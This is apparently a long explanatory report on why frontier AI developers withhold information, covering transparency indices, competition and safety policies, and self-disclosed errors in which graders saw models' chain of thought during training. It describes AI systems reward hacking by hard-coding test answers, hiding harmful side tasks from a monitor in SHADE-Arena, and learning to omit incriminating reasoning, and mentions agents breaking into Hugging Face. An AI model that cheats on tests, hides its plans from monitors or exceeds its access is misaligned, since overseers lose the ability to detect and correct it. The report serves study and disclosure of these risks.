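Google opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March 2025 and published a short model card about three weeks later. Google explained the delay by saying that the first release was experimental. British lawmakers objected that the company had publicly committed to publishing such documents. A card published after release comes too late to help anyone who might have argued against releasing the model, and it does little to help people decide whether to adopt it.

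Google did not repeat the delay with Argon, although competition was no weaker in 2026. Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced in *Gemini 4 Argon* that the model was available to everyone on 13 October, and Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page gives the same date for the model's card. A developer in a race can evidently publish on time if it has enough reason to. Google's reason may have been the public criticism it had drawn by then or the new legal duties it faced.

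The Financial Times interviewed seven current and former Google DeepMind researchers and reported in April 2025 that the company had also made it harder for its researchers to publish papers. The company had tightened its internal review and introduced a six-month embargo on generative AI papers that it considered strategic. Some former researchers said it was most reluctant to release work that competitors could exploit or that made Gemini look bad beside other models. A temporary embargo suits the first concern well, because a method becomes less valuable to rivals as they discover it themselves. The second concern is about reputation and gives the company no reason to withhold findings that flatter it.

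### Hidden reasoning

Most developers now hide their models' chain of thought or show users only a summary. OpenAI began this with o1-preview, its first reasoning model, in September 2024. Its reasons included competitive advantage and the option of monitoring the reasoning for misconduct.

The competitive reason for withholding a model's chain of thought is that rivals could use it for distillation, which means training their own models on its outputs. The full reasoning is much better training material than the final answer because it shows how to reach that answer. Distillation needs few examples, so a developer that displayed every chain of thought would give rivals far more than they need.

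In *An Alien Mind* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, now OpenAI's chief scientist, writes that the company hid the chain of thought mainly to protect it from "supervision pressure", and that preventing distillation was secondary. If millions of customers could read the reasoning, OpenAI would soon have to make it polite and presentable. Training would then reward reasoning that looks good, making the reasoning less useful for monitoring.

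This is a serious argument, and the one case in which secrecy towards users may directly improve safety. But it doesn't require hiding the reasoning from everybody. OpenAI has released open-weight models whose chains of thought anybody can read, and it avoided training that reasoning directly. Those models were weaker than its best ones, so rivals had less to gain by copying them. Outside safety researchers could also study the reasoning of closed models without creating much pressure to tidy it up. The danger of distillation better explains why a company might refuse them access.

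The two motives may soon become easier to tell apart. Pachocki reports that OpenAI can rely less and less on reading the chain of thought, partly because models increasingly mix their reasoning with messages and tool use that OpenAI has to supervise. If monitoring loses most of its value and developers still hide the reasoning, the wish to keep it useful for monitoring will no longer be a good explanation.

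### How much does competition explain?

The history does not establish why companies withhold information, because too much changed between GPT-3 and the years after GPT-4. ChatGPT attracted money and competitors, the models became more capable, and rights holders began to sue. What companies withhold is better evidence of their motives, since each possible motive would lead them to hide different things.

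Competition seems to explain only part of what developers withhold. A company worried about competitors should hide whatever would help them build a better model, which fits the silence about architecture, training methods and RL tasks. It also fits OpenAI's willingness to announce more than 100,000 chips, since that figure impresses customers and investors without telling a rival how to use them. But if competition were the only reason, the companies with the largest lead should be the most secretive, since they have the most to lose, while challengers might publish to attract users and researchers. Moonshot fits this pattern. Meta does not, because it became more secretive in 2025 without being the leader. xAI is also a challenger, yet Stanford HAI found that it had shared no information about the data used to build its models.

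Fear of copyright claims would explain why a company is vague about where its text came from, especially books, but not why it hides the number of parameters or how a grader works. OpenAI's vagueness about Books1 and Books2 in 2020 suggests such a fear, because the company was then open about nearly everything that would have helped a competitor. The general answers on the EU forms also fit this explanation, although a list of good websites would be useful to a rival too. Sutskever's remark that data is technology shows how easily a company can give a competitive reason for a silence that also protects it in court.

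Theft of a model's weights is a real danger, but it mostly justifies secrecy about security measures rather than training methods. A thief who copies the weights has the finished model and doesn't need to know how it was trained. Companies should therefore withhold the details of their defences, as OpenAI does when it lists encryption and access controls for Astra's saved copies without explaining how they work. The security and competitive reasons for secrecy overlap when the likely thief is a rival or a foreign government, since both would also want the training methods.

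Preventing misuse is an even weaker reason to hide the basic facts of training. Criminals need access to a capable model, and knowing its size does not help them. Very few could afford to follow a frontier training recipe. Preventing misuse is a much better reason to withhold the weights, working methods for defeating a model's refusals, or a list of the dangerous biology papers that a developer filtered out of its training data. The argument for hiding training methods will become stronger if training becomes much cheaper.

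Documentation also takes time, and staff in a hurry may put it off, which could explain a late model card or even a missing report. It can't explain why the training section of a 200-page system card leaves out the number of parameters, which would take one line to state. Competition may still cause some of the delays, since it leaves staff with less time.

Stanford HAI argues that a company's own priorities matter more than industry-wide incentives, citing the wide range of scores in a transparency index, with IBM at the top and xAI and Midjourney at the bottom. The range does show that not every AI company has to be secretive, but these companies face different incentives. IBM sells to businesses that may want to know where a model's data came from, and it isn't competing to build the most capable model. It would be better to compare companies at the frontier, and the current documents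 of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are much more alike.

Competition therefore best explains why developers withhold architecture and training methods, where OpenAI's stated reason matches what it withheld. Copyright explains the silence about data sources at least as well as competition does. Neither explains well why a developer would withhold a finding that its model behaves badly, unless the finding would also reveal a method.

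### Competition and safety work

Competition may lead companies to take fewer precautions as well as to publish less. The Financial Times reported in April 2025, citing eight people familiar with the process, that OpenAI had cut the time for safety testing from months to days. Testers had six months with GPT-4, but some had less than a week with o3, a later model. The sources blamed pressure to release quickly and stay ahead, while OpenAI said that it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them. Automation could save a lot of time without making the tests worse, but some of the sources said that testing had become less thorough.

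Companies' written safety policies also take account of what rivals do. OpenAI announced in April 2025 that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Fortune (2025) quoted Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks, as saying that "the race to the bottom is speeding up". Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of OpenAI, took the announcement to mean that none of the company's safety promises were fixed.

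OpenAI's conditions were that it would have to judge that the change did not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change, keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's, and share information to support that claim. These conditions limit how far a single company could lower its safeguards. They do less to prevent a gradual decline, because a second company following the same rule could then lower its safeguards to just above OpenAI's new level.

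Before OpenAI wrote its clause, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had also stated in writing that competition could affect their precautions. Anthropic's policy of October 2024 allowed it to lower its required safeguards if a rival passed a danger threshold without equivalent protection. Anthropic reasoned that it would then be adding little to the total risk. Google DeepMind's framework of February 2025 made some of its measures depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. The clauses do not show that any company has lowered a safeguard because of a rival.

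To invoke a clause that lets it weaken its safeguards in response to danger from a rival, a company has to know what the rival's safeguards are, and developers tend to keep those details private. If the company overestimates the danger, it may weaken its own protections unnecessarily. The missile race involved the same problem of private information, but about weapons rather than precautions.

### Calls to slow down

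By September 2026, senior people at the leading companies were publicly asking for restraint. Pachocki wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. He hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until the field had a shared set of safety standards, which outside auditors, governments or international bodies could enforce.

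In the same essay, he explains that OpenAI is concentrating its research on self-improving AI systems because it believes there is no other way to stay at the frontier. He adds that the field as a whole should not necessarily speed up this research. This resembles the race models, in which each competitor would prefer a slower pace but expects to lose if it slows down alone.

OpenAI published a second post the same day, on how much AI had sped up the company's own research. Fortune (2026) reported that the number of experiments per researcher had reached its highest level since OpenAI began counting in January 2025. OpenAI also disclosed that more than half of the successful tasks that took agents four to eight hours had needed a person to intervene at least once. Governments and the public can use such figures to judge how close AI research is to full automation, but every competitor can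 also see from them that OpenAI is speeding up.

At Anthropic the warnings came from researchers. *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026) reported that Jacob Coxon had announced he was leaving the company because he thought it and OpenAI were racing towards self-improving superintelligence. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him about the danger, though he did not go as far as asking the company to stop. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that it did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence.

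The US government was unwilling to impose a pause. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the country could not pause because China would not. New York state assembly member Alex Bores distrusted the companies, pointing out that technology firms have often called for one thing in public while paying lobbyists to seek the opposite.

Bores's objection is fair, because a company gives up very little by calling for a slowdown. A call for rules that bind everyone can also suit a leading company that wants to keep its rivals from catching up. Actions that set a company back are better evidence than such calls. OpenAI paused parts of its frontier development after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. But that incident was public and embarrassing, so the pause is weak evidence that OpenAI would stop because of a danger only its own staff knew about.

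Pachocki's proposal would also require OpenAI to disclose more than it does now. To enforce a shared standard for continued training, an auditor would have to know what a company is training and what its tests have found. The public would not need to see this material, but rivals would need some reason to trust the auditor's conclusion.

### The case for secrecy

The best argument for secrecy is that a careful developer needs a lead over less careful ones. Bostrom argued that a developer that has shared its methods may be unable to stop and deal with a danger before a less careful one overtakes it. Publication also cannot be undone, and it helps every developer, including those that ignore safety. Anthropic used a version of this argument when it limited Claude's help with building frontier models.

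The argument holds only if the company will use its lead to take precautions, and outsiders can do little to check that it will. OpenAI's pause is some evidence that a company would, but the reports of shortened testing are evidence against this. A company that asks for secrecy on these grounds should be willing to show somebody how long it tested its models and when it last delayed one.

Secrecy may also preserve less of a lead than companies hope. Moonshot came within a few points of the best American models without their training recipes, which suggests that a developer can't count on secrecy to keep rivals a year behind. This doesn't show that secrecy is useless, because Moonshot could learn something from the products themselves and might have come closer with the recipes.

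Even if the argument is sound, it justifies withholding only information that would help competitors catch up. A detailed account of a new reinforcement learning method would clearly help them. The number of parameters might help a little, by showing them how large a model is worth building. The length of the testing period would help very little.

The argument also doesn't justify keeping methods from people who would hold them in confidence. OpenAI accepted this in the GPT-4 report, where it said it planned to share further technical details with outside advisers who could help it weigh competition and safety against the scientific value of openness. Those advisers could have told OpenAI that it was withholding too much, but OpenAI would still have decided what to withhold.

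## What the transparency indices measure and find

It is hard to judge what a company's documents leave out without knowing what other companies disclose, so several research groups put the same questions to many developers and score the answers. The best-known result is the Foundation Model Transparency Index. Researchers from Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT produce it, and Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) publishes it. A foundation model is a general-purpose model on which people build other products, so the term covers frontier models and many smaller ones.

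### How the Stanford index works

The index has 100 yes-or-no indicators, each worth one point. In the latest edition, 34 cover the resources that went into a model, such as data and computing. Another 30 cover the model itself, including its size, its risks and how the company released it. The other 36 cover its use, including the company's rules for users and its monitoring after release.

For *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) wrote to 23 companies in April 2025. Seven agreed to report on their flagship model indicator by indicator: AI21 Labs, Amazon, Google, IBM, Meta, OpenAI and Writer. The team compiled reports from public documents for six others it thought too important to leave out: Alibaba, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Midjourney, Mistral and xAI. Two team members scored every answer separately. They agreed 89% of the time and settled the rest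 by discussion.

Each company then saw its draft scores and could correct or add to its answers. This stage raised the average score by nearly 10 points, and AI21 Labs gained 19. A company's score therefore depends partly on how much work its staff put into answering.

Indicator 21 shows how the scoring works. The question is whether the company discloses how much computing it used in the model's final training run. To earn the point, a company must give a figure to at least one significant digit, include every stage of training and explain how it measured the amount. In Stanford CRFM's *IBM Transparency Report*, IBM answered that its chips had worked for a total of 832,102 hours, at 6.8 × 10¹⁷ operations per chip per hour:

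832,102 × 6.8 × 10¹⁷ ≈ 5.66 × 10²³ operations.

Only two companies, IBM and Writer, earned this point. OpenAI did not, because the answer in Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, which covers the model o3, is "Not disclosed".

The scorers were lenient in accepting IBM's figure for Granite 3.0, since the index lists Granite 3.3 as the model under assessment. They were stricter about vague answers. In Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report*, Google wrote that it acquired data using "most of these industry methods" and gave examples of what it had collected, but it got no point because it did not state which methods it used.

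Wan and colleagues disclose that the Stanford institutes behind the index have partnerships with Google and IBM. CRFM publishes the answers and the reason for each score, so readers can check for favouritism.

### The scores

*The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) reports an average score of 37 for the 10 developers assessed in 2023. The average rose to 58 in 2024, with 14 developers, and fell to about 41 in December 2025, with 13. IBM scored 95 in 2025, the highest in the index's history. Writer was second with 72 and AI21 Labs third with 66. Anthropic came fourth, 20 points behind AI21 Labs. xAI and Midjourney, which makes an image generator, came last with 14 each.

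Companies disclosed least about what went into their models. On average they earned 15% of the points for the basic properties of their training data, such as its size and mix of languages, and eight of the 13 companies earned none. The average for computing power was 26%. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each earned at most three of the 34 points for resources. Wan and colleagues add that the companies whose models are thought to have used the most computing power were the most secretive about it.

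Twelve of the 13 companies published results on their model's capabilities, but only AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI both tested for risks before release and published the results with the model. Wan and colleagues suggest that capability scores help sell a model, while evidence of risk could expose the company to lawsuits. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests, which matters because a model can score well on questions it has already seen.

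### How much of the fall is real

The average score fell by 17 points in the 2025 edition, but the team also changed the questions and raised the standard, so the drop doesn't necessarily mean that companies became less open. Only nine of the 100 indicators stayed the same. Another 55 were new, and the team rewrote, split or merged older ones to make the other 36. A company could once earn a point by describing its model's capabilities as vaguely as "text generation". In 2025 it had to list the capabilities it had specifically optimised for after pretraining.

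The set of companies also changed. The nine companies in both the 2024 and 2025 editions averaged 49 in 2025, only about 5 or 6 points lower than in 2024. The four companies scored for the first time (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) averaged less than 22. Among the nine, large rises and falls partly cancelled out, as seven companies fell while IBM rose by 31 points and Writer by 16.

The third change was a drop in the share of companies that agreed to submit their own report, from 74% to 30%, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). Companies that wrote their own reports scored an average of 54 in 2025, while those whose reports the team compiled averaged 25. This may be partly because secretive companies are less willing to take part. But a company that writes its own report can also include information it has never published, which the team cannot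 do.

Poor searching probably doesn't explain the low scores on training. For the six companies that had not submitted reports, Wan and colleagues ran an AI search agent alongside their own search. The agent found much that the human team had missed about how the companies' models were used, but it found extra information on data, computing and other resources for at most one indicator per company.

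These changes affect some companies' declines more than others. Mistral fell the most, from 55 to 18, but it wrote its own report only in 2024, and its flagship changed from an open-weight model to a closed one. Meta fell from 60 to 31 and OpenAI from 49 to 35, even though both wrote their own reports in both years. Stricter questions could still account for some of those two declines, but IBM and Writer improved despite them.

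The rise between 2023 and 2024 also came partly from a change in method. The team searched for public information itself in 2023 but asked companies to report in 2024. In response, companies published new information on an average of about 17 indicators each. The public did learn more in 2024, mainly because the team had asked companies for the information.

When a company answers a question one year but not the next, that is clearer evidence of growing secrecy, because it does not depend on the average score.

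| Company | Disclosed in 2024 | Disclosed in 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI21 Labs | 1.2 trillion tokens of training data; 6 × 10²³ operations of computing | Neither figure |
| OpenAI | Microsoft Azure as its computing provider | No provider |
| OpenAI | How reviewers and software detected misuse, and how it warned or banned users | A brief remark about refusing some image requests |
| Meta | The kinds of harmful behaviour it considered for Llama 2 | Nothing similar for Llama 4 |
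| Meta | 16,000 chips of a named type | The type of chip and 7.38 million hours of use, but not the number of chips |

The last case is a weak example of secrecy. An outsider can estimate the total computing from the type of chip and the hours of use, but not from the number of chips alone, so Meta's newer answer is arguably more useful. The other cases are real losses of transparency, though the companies only said less about new models and didn't retract anything they had published.

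Wan and colleagues link these losses to AI's shift from a research field to a commercial market. Competition is most plausible as an explanation for AI21's silence about data and computing. It is harder to see what a rival would gain from learning whose data centres OpenAI rents or how it bans abusive users.

The December 2025 edition is still the most recent, so the average score has not fallen a second time. That score is sometimes misdated. FoxxeLabs' *Stanford AI Index 2026* (2026), for example, gives it as a 2026 score. The mistake is understandable, because Stanford's separate annual AI Index repeated the number in 2026 and a journal published the paper by Wan and colleagues that year.

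### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades companies on safety more broadly, with openness as only one part of the grade. The Summer 2026 edition covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six areas, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. The Institute's staff gathered the evidence and sent the companies a survey, which five returned. Seven outside experts then gave letter grades in the areas they knew best. One of them, Robert Trager, co-wrote the race model in which luck also matters.

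For information sharing, Anthropic received a B+, while OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a B−. Meta got a D+. Z.ai (a Chinese developer), Alibaba and xAI each got a D, and DeepSeek and Mistral each got a D−. Information sharing was the best area for each of the top three companies. No company's overall grade was higher than C+.

These grades measure a different kind of openness from Stanford's. Two of the area's ten indicators concern published instructions to the model and descriptions of how it should behave. Five concern voluntary cooperation, such as signing the EU's code of practice, returning the Institute's own survey and endorsing a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. The others cover incident reports, frankness about extreme risks, and lobbying on AI laws. None covers training data, computing or architecture, so a company can get a good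 grade without revealing how it trained its model. It can also lose marks for disagreeing with the Institute about policy.

The table compares the two indices. The percentages are the share of points each company earned on four of Stanford's topics. "Model information" covers facts such as size and architecture, and "mitigations" are measures that reduce the model's risks.

| Company | Stanford total, 2025 | Model information | Computing | Risks | Mitigations | Institute's grade for information sharing, 2026 |
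| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IBM | 95 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 80% | Not graded |
| Anthropic | 46 | 25% | 0% | 60% | 80% | B+ |
| Google | 41 | 0% | 11% | 20% | 40% | B− |
| OpenAI | 35 | 0% | 0% | 60% | 80% | B− |
| DeepSeek | 32 | 75% | 44% | 20% | 20% | D− |
| Meta | 31 | 75% | 22% | 20% | 0% | D+ |
| Alibaba | 26 | 75% | 11% | 0% | 0% | D |
| Mistral | 18 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 20% | D− |
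| xAI | 14 | 0% | 11% | 0% | 0% | D |

OpenAI and DeepSeek are only three points apart on Stanford's index, but a single transparency score doesn't show that they disclosed nearly opposite things. DeepSeek described its model and some of its computing but said little about risks. OpenAI reported on risks and mitigations but kept quiet about its model and computing. The Institute's reviewers valued what OpenAI disclosed much more highly than what DeepSeek disclosed.

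The Institute's grades are harder to check than Stanford's scores. Reviewers decided for themselves how much weight to give each indicator, and the Institute keeps their individual grades confidential. It also acknowledges that it has to assume companies' official reports are true.

Still, the report contains facts that a yes-or-no score would miss. OpenAI was the only company to disclose how its outside testing related to its internal use of a model, and it said this testing "was only completed after some period of broad internal use". Charnock and colleagues want companies to publish this kind of safety finding, and a competitor could do little with it.

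### The AI Agent Index

Unlike these two indices, the AI Agent Index concentrates on agents. For *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, which came out in February 2026, Staufer, Feng and colleagues collected public information about 30 prominent agents and asked the developers for corrections. They found no results from the developer's own safety tests for 25 of the 30, and no information about outside testing for 23.

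Thirteen of the agents could work with a high degree of independence. Developers had published safety tests of the agent itself for only four of these: OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent and Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code and Google's Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. Tests of the underlying model are only a partial substitute, because the same model can do much more damage with a terminal and a customer's passwords than in a chat window.

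Most of the 30 agents run on models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. A company that builds an agent on another company's model usually has no access to the training records, so it cannot disclose how the model's tendencies arose unless the developer shares that information.

### Does racing explain the scores?

Some companies say that competition limits what they disclose. Anthropic gave the same reason for withholding information on 27 of Stanford's 100 indicators, which was "to protect competitive advantages and intellectual property". Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* shows that the company gave this reason even for withholding the names of the largest public datasets it had trained on. Anthropic had agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright suit, so it may also have been concerned about legal risk.

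Google argued that the amount of computing and the number of parameters, combined with other facts about a model, could let competitors work out its approach. This is a reasonable argument against publishing everything at once, but a less convincing one for publishing neither number, since Google could release one and withhold the rest.

Wan and colleagues attribute most of the variation to companies' own priorities, since IBM earned every point for resources while Mistral and Midjourney earned none. But the top-scoring companies are far from the frontier race, judging by what their models cost. IBM put the total cost of its Granite 3 8B model at $10 million and Writer put its model's at $7–8 million, compared with hundreds of millions for a leading frontier model. Both companies have far less to lose than OpenAI if somebody copies their methods, so their example doesn't show how much OpenAI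 could publish without hurting its business.

IBM and Writer also have different customers from OpenAI. Wan and colleagues sorted the companies by whether they offered a mobile app, direct access for software developers, or both. The four that sold mainly to businesses had an average transparency score of 68, and the other nine averaged 29. A business that builds a product on a model takes on some of the model's risks, so it is more likely than a chatbot user to notice when a developer withholds information and to think worse of the developer for it.

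Amazon, the exception among the four, sells mainly to businesses but scored 39, close to Google and OpenAI. One company is not much evidence, but Amazon's score suggests that having business customers may not be enough to keep a large developer transparent. One company that declined to take part told the team that this sort of transparency was inappropriate for a company that sells to businesses.

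Open-weight developers did better than closed ones, averaging 50 against 35. Most of that difference comes from IBM and AI21 Labs, which are both open and focused on businesses. Without the four business-focused companies, the open developers (Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba) averaged 30 and the closed ones 28. These three open developers did disclose much more than their closed competitors about their models' size and architecture, but the weights reveal most of that anyway.

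Five large American developers, Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI and Meta, belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety. All five scored between 31 and 46, in the middle of the table, and DeepSeek was the only other company in that range. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid a very low score but gain little from a high one. The researchers know of no evidence that the Forum coordinates what its members disclose.

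Anthropic and OpenAI were especially similar, with the same result on 85 of the 100 indicators. If each had kept its total score but chosen its disclosures at random, they would have matched on about 51. The real baseline is higher, because nearly every company discloses some things, such as its terms of use, and almost none discloses others. But 85 is still a lot. A race could produce this similarity, since a company that only needs to look as open as its closest rival has no reason to disclose more, but similar legal advice could also produce it.

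The race to AGI alone does not easily explain why Midjourney and Mistral disclosed less than OpenAI. Midjourney makes images, and Mistral is well behind the leaders. They may be protecting themselves from ordinary commercial rivals. Midjourney also faces legal risk over copyright, as film studios sued it in 2025.

Competition became much more intense between 2023 and 2025. Over the same period, among the six companies scored in every edition, Meta and OpenAI fell from the top two places to the bottom two, while Anthropic gained 10 points and Amazon gained 27. Changes in method make these comparisons rough, but they suggest that racing does not make every company more secretive.

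Scores by topic are better evidence than total scores that competition discourages disclosure. OpenAI and Anthropic earned no points for disclosing their computing or the properties of their data, which rivals could use, but earned 80% of the points for mitigations, which matter less to rivals. If they were simply careless about transparency, they would probably have scored badly on both. However, the index covers only 13 companies, which differ in many ways, so it cannot separate the effect of competition from the effects of copyright, customers and company culture.

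### What a high score leaves out

Stanford's index weights every indicator equally. OpenAI earned as much for naming its web crawler as for testing o3's risks before release. All 13 companies got points for publishing their terms of use and a log of changes to the model, neither of which would alter many people's view of how dangerous the model is.

A yes-or-no indicator also does not measure how much a company found out. IBM earned its point for evaluating risks by reporting seven scores, between 0.81 and 0.87, from a test of how its model handles subjects such as violence, deception and drug abuse. Anthropic and OpenAI earned the same point with much longer evaluations that covered dangers such as help with biological weapons. Unlike the other two, IBM published its code and prompts, which is valuable because others can repeat the test. But its perfect score for risks does not mean that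 outsiders know more about the dangers of Granite than about those of Claude.

Companies that train in simpler ways also earn points more easily. IBM earned five points by stating that it had not trained on its customers' data or commissioned new data from people. That disclosure is useful, but a company that did both would have had to reveal its sources, its instructions to workers and their pay to earn the same five points. Companies can even get a point for explaining that a contract forbids them to answer.

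The largest gap concerns reinforcement learning. None of the 100 indicators covers graders or training environments, though much of an agent's behaviour comes from them. The closest two concern the objective of each training stage and the capabilities the company optimised for. The developer whose bug-fixing agent learned to hard-code delivery dates could earn nearly every point without revealing that its grader checked only three postcodes. Anthropic's seven pages on training problems in the Fable 5.1 card would add very little to its score, though they tell outsiders something about how the model might cheat.

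Stanford's scores also describe only one flagship model per company, which the team selected in May 2025. They don't cover any more powerful models that a company keeps for its own use. The Institute looks at internal use, but under a separate heading from information sharing.

Better indicators could close some of these gaps, because companies respond to questions. An earlier study found that 11 of the 16 companies that had promised the US government to protect their models' weights had published nothing by the end of 2024 about how they did so. In Stanford's 2025 index, eight of the 13 companies disclosed their measures, some for the first time because the index had an indicator for it. The eight included Anthropic and Google, which had both cited security as a reason for withholding other information. It would be no harder for companies to say whether their graders had ever rewarded cheating,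 and they would not have to publish their tasks to do so.

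## Training mistakes that developers disclosed themselves

In spring 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each reported that they had accidentally graded some of their models' chains of thought during reinforcement learning. Both companies try to avoid this because it can make a model's written reasoning a poorer guide to what the model will do. Stanford's index has no question about such grading. No customer could have discovered the mistake, because it leaves no obvious trace in a model's answers and the records that would reveal it are inside the company.

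### How a grader can spoil the reasoning

The coding agent that hard-codes the right delivery dates for three postcodes might first write in its reasoning that it can't find the bug and will just return the dates the tests expect. A grader that checks only the test results would give it full marks. This trains the agent to cheat but doesn't discourage it from stating its plan in its reasoning, so a monitor that reads the reasoning can still catch the cheating.

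If the grader is a model that also sees the reasoning and takes marks off for the admission, the agent can avoid the penalty by fixing the bug properly or by hard-coding the dates without mentioning it. If the bug is hard to fix, the second is easier to learn, so training may remove the admissions faster than it removes the cheating.

The OpenAI researchers who found this effect also noted that such pressure may improve a model's performance for a while, which makes it tempting. They advised developers not to apply it strongly to frontier models, in a passage that Mowshowitz quoted in *The Most Forbidden Technique*.

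The damage is probably limited. According to *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, a post by Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to guard against misaligned AI, this kind of training mostly changes what a model writes down. It does much less to help the model solve hard problems without writing anything. A model that needs several steps to plan a break-in would still have to write them out, but it could more easily omit remarks about its own motives, because the task doesn't require them.

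### Anthropic's errors

The first known case at Anthropic involved Claude Opus 4, a 2025 model. Redwood attributes it to Anthropic's unclear priorities about whether to keep graders from seeing the model's reasoning, and credits METR and Anthropic with clarifying the matter. In December 2025, Anthropic added a paragraph to its Opus 4.5 system card saying it had continued its practice of not training on the chain of thought.

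Two months later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 disclosed that a technical error had let the model's reasoning affect its reward in fewer than one in 10,000 training episodes. In all of these episodes, a simulated user had asked for a long report on a subject related to misuse. The episodes came disproportionately late in training, so they may have influenced the finished model more than their number suggests.

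Anthropic disclosed the larger error on 7 April, in its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview. In about 8% of that model's reinforcement learning episodes, the code that computed the reward had access to the chain of thought. The affected tasks were operating a computer through its screen, office work, and a small set of problems in science and mathematics. The same error had affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, but Anthropic gave the 8% figure only for Mythos Preview.

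This made two statements from February misleading. The card for Opus 4.6 had mentioned only the tiny error. In its *Sabotage Risk Report* on the same model, Anthropic had written that it did not train models in ways that would directly reward them for making their reasoning look a particular way. In April it repeated the sentence but added the word "generally". Anthropic's account of the larger error doesn't say when it was discovered, so readers can't tell whether anyone at the company knew about it in February.

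The omitted information affects how readers should interpret a published test. In SHADE-Arena, a model has to complete a harmful side task while a weaker model watches for anything suspicious. Opus 4.5 mentioned the side task in its reasoning 74% of the time, and Opus 4.6 only 26%. In the February card, Anthropic suggested that this was because the new model had learned from the reasoning of older ones and because it sometimes wrote text resembling its reasoning in its answers to users, where graders could see it. Accidental grading of its reasoning on a larger scale is a third possible cause, which nobody outside Anthropic could have considered until April.

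Mythos Preview was slightly better than its predecessors at keeping the side task secret. When it reasoned at length, it completed the task unnoticed about 3.8% of the time, compared with roughly 0% for earlier models. Anthropic thought the error might have contributed to abilities like this but didn't know how much it had changed the model's reasoning.

Later models provide some evidence that the effect was small. Commenters on a forum copy of *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT* pointed out that the error had also affected 7.8% of episodes for Opus 4.7, and far fewer for Opus 4.8. One commenter, citing Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8, reported that this reduction had no significant effect on how often the model evaded the monitor in SHADE-Arena. But other differences between the two models could have masked an effect.

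Anthropic had also checked whether Opus 4.6 hid information in its choice of words or punctuation. It trained one copy of the base model on 11,000 of Opus 4.6's mathematical chains of thought, and another on paraphrases of them, which would have erased most hidden codes. The two copies did about equally well on a mathematics competition, so the reasoning probably contained no useful hidden code. The test doesn't show whether the model leaves things out of its reasoning.

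A fault in one model's reasoning may also pass to the next. Anthropic first trains its models on the reasoning of earlier Claude models, which had learned from still earlier ones. Some of the oldest had an incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning. One of Redwood's authors guesses that Claude models reveal less in their reasoning than OpenAI's do. He suspects the accidents matter less than the lack of a strong separation between Claude's reasoning and its answers, which means that training on the answers also changes the reasoning.

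Anthropic wrote in the April update that the code sometimes included preference models, which score a response by how good it seems overall. Such a model could easily give a lower score to a response with a stated plan to cheat. One commenter on the forum argued that the error was harmless, because if the grader only checked whether the model had finished an office task, the reasoning would not have affected the score even though the grader could see it. That may be true of some episodes.

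Anthropic cut some details from this part of the update to protect its intellectual property, so the public can't tell whether they would change a reader's conclusions. The company gave the full text to an internal team that tests its safety claims and planned to give it to some outside reviewers, who would also comment on whether the cuts were appropriate.

### Could Anthropic have found the error sooner?

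Redwood believes it could have, and cheaply. It suggests that somebody should have looked at 100 random examples of exactly what the graders received. If 8% of episodes had the fault, the chance that at least one would turn up in such a sample is

1 − 0.92¹⁰⁰ ≈ 99.98%.

The same check would have had at most about a 1% chance of catching the smaller error, which affected fewer than one episode in 10,000. For rare faults, Redwood proposes an automatic test that alters only the reasoning in an episode and checks whether the score changes. Redwood estimates that noticing the larger error in Opus 4.6 or Sonnet 4.6 would have taken a few hours of work, and that a fairly reliable process for catching such errors before training would have taken one person a couple of weeks.

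Redwood describes its own account of what happened inside Anthropic as wild speculation. It suspects that many teams built training environments in parallel and nobody was responsible for checking all of them. Its estimates may therefore be too low, since a check is easy to design once you know what to look for. But Anthropic knew by February, when it disclosed the smaller error, that a technical fault could expose the reasoning. Redwood argues that the company should then have changed its process to prevent all mistakes of this kind.

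Anthropic's other safeguards were not designed to catch a grader that has access to too much information. The company monitors how its models behave in training, and when it tested an important part of this system on realistic examples of reward hacking, the system flagged about 90% of them as severe. But the grader's excess access is a fault in the code, and the model may behave normally while it is being graded.

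In Anthropic's favour, Redwood notes that the company didn't rely much on the chain of thought to argue that its models were safe, so it had less reason to protect it than to protect more important evidence. Redwood also thanked Anthropic for reporting the problem openly. Anthropic does not appear to have answered the criticism in public. It had already conceded in the April update that errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security showed less rigour than more capable models would need.

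### OpenAI's error

OpenAI published its own report, *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL*, in May 2026. It had built a system to detect when a grader could see the chain of thought, and it found this fault in several recent models when it ran the system on past training runs. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* discusses two of them, GPT-5.4 Instant and GPT-5.4 Thinking. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the faulty grader scored 1.5% of the attempts in the affected part of training.

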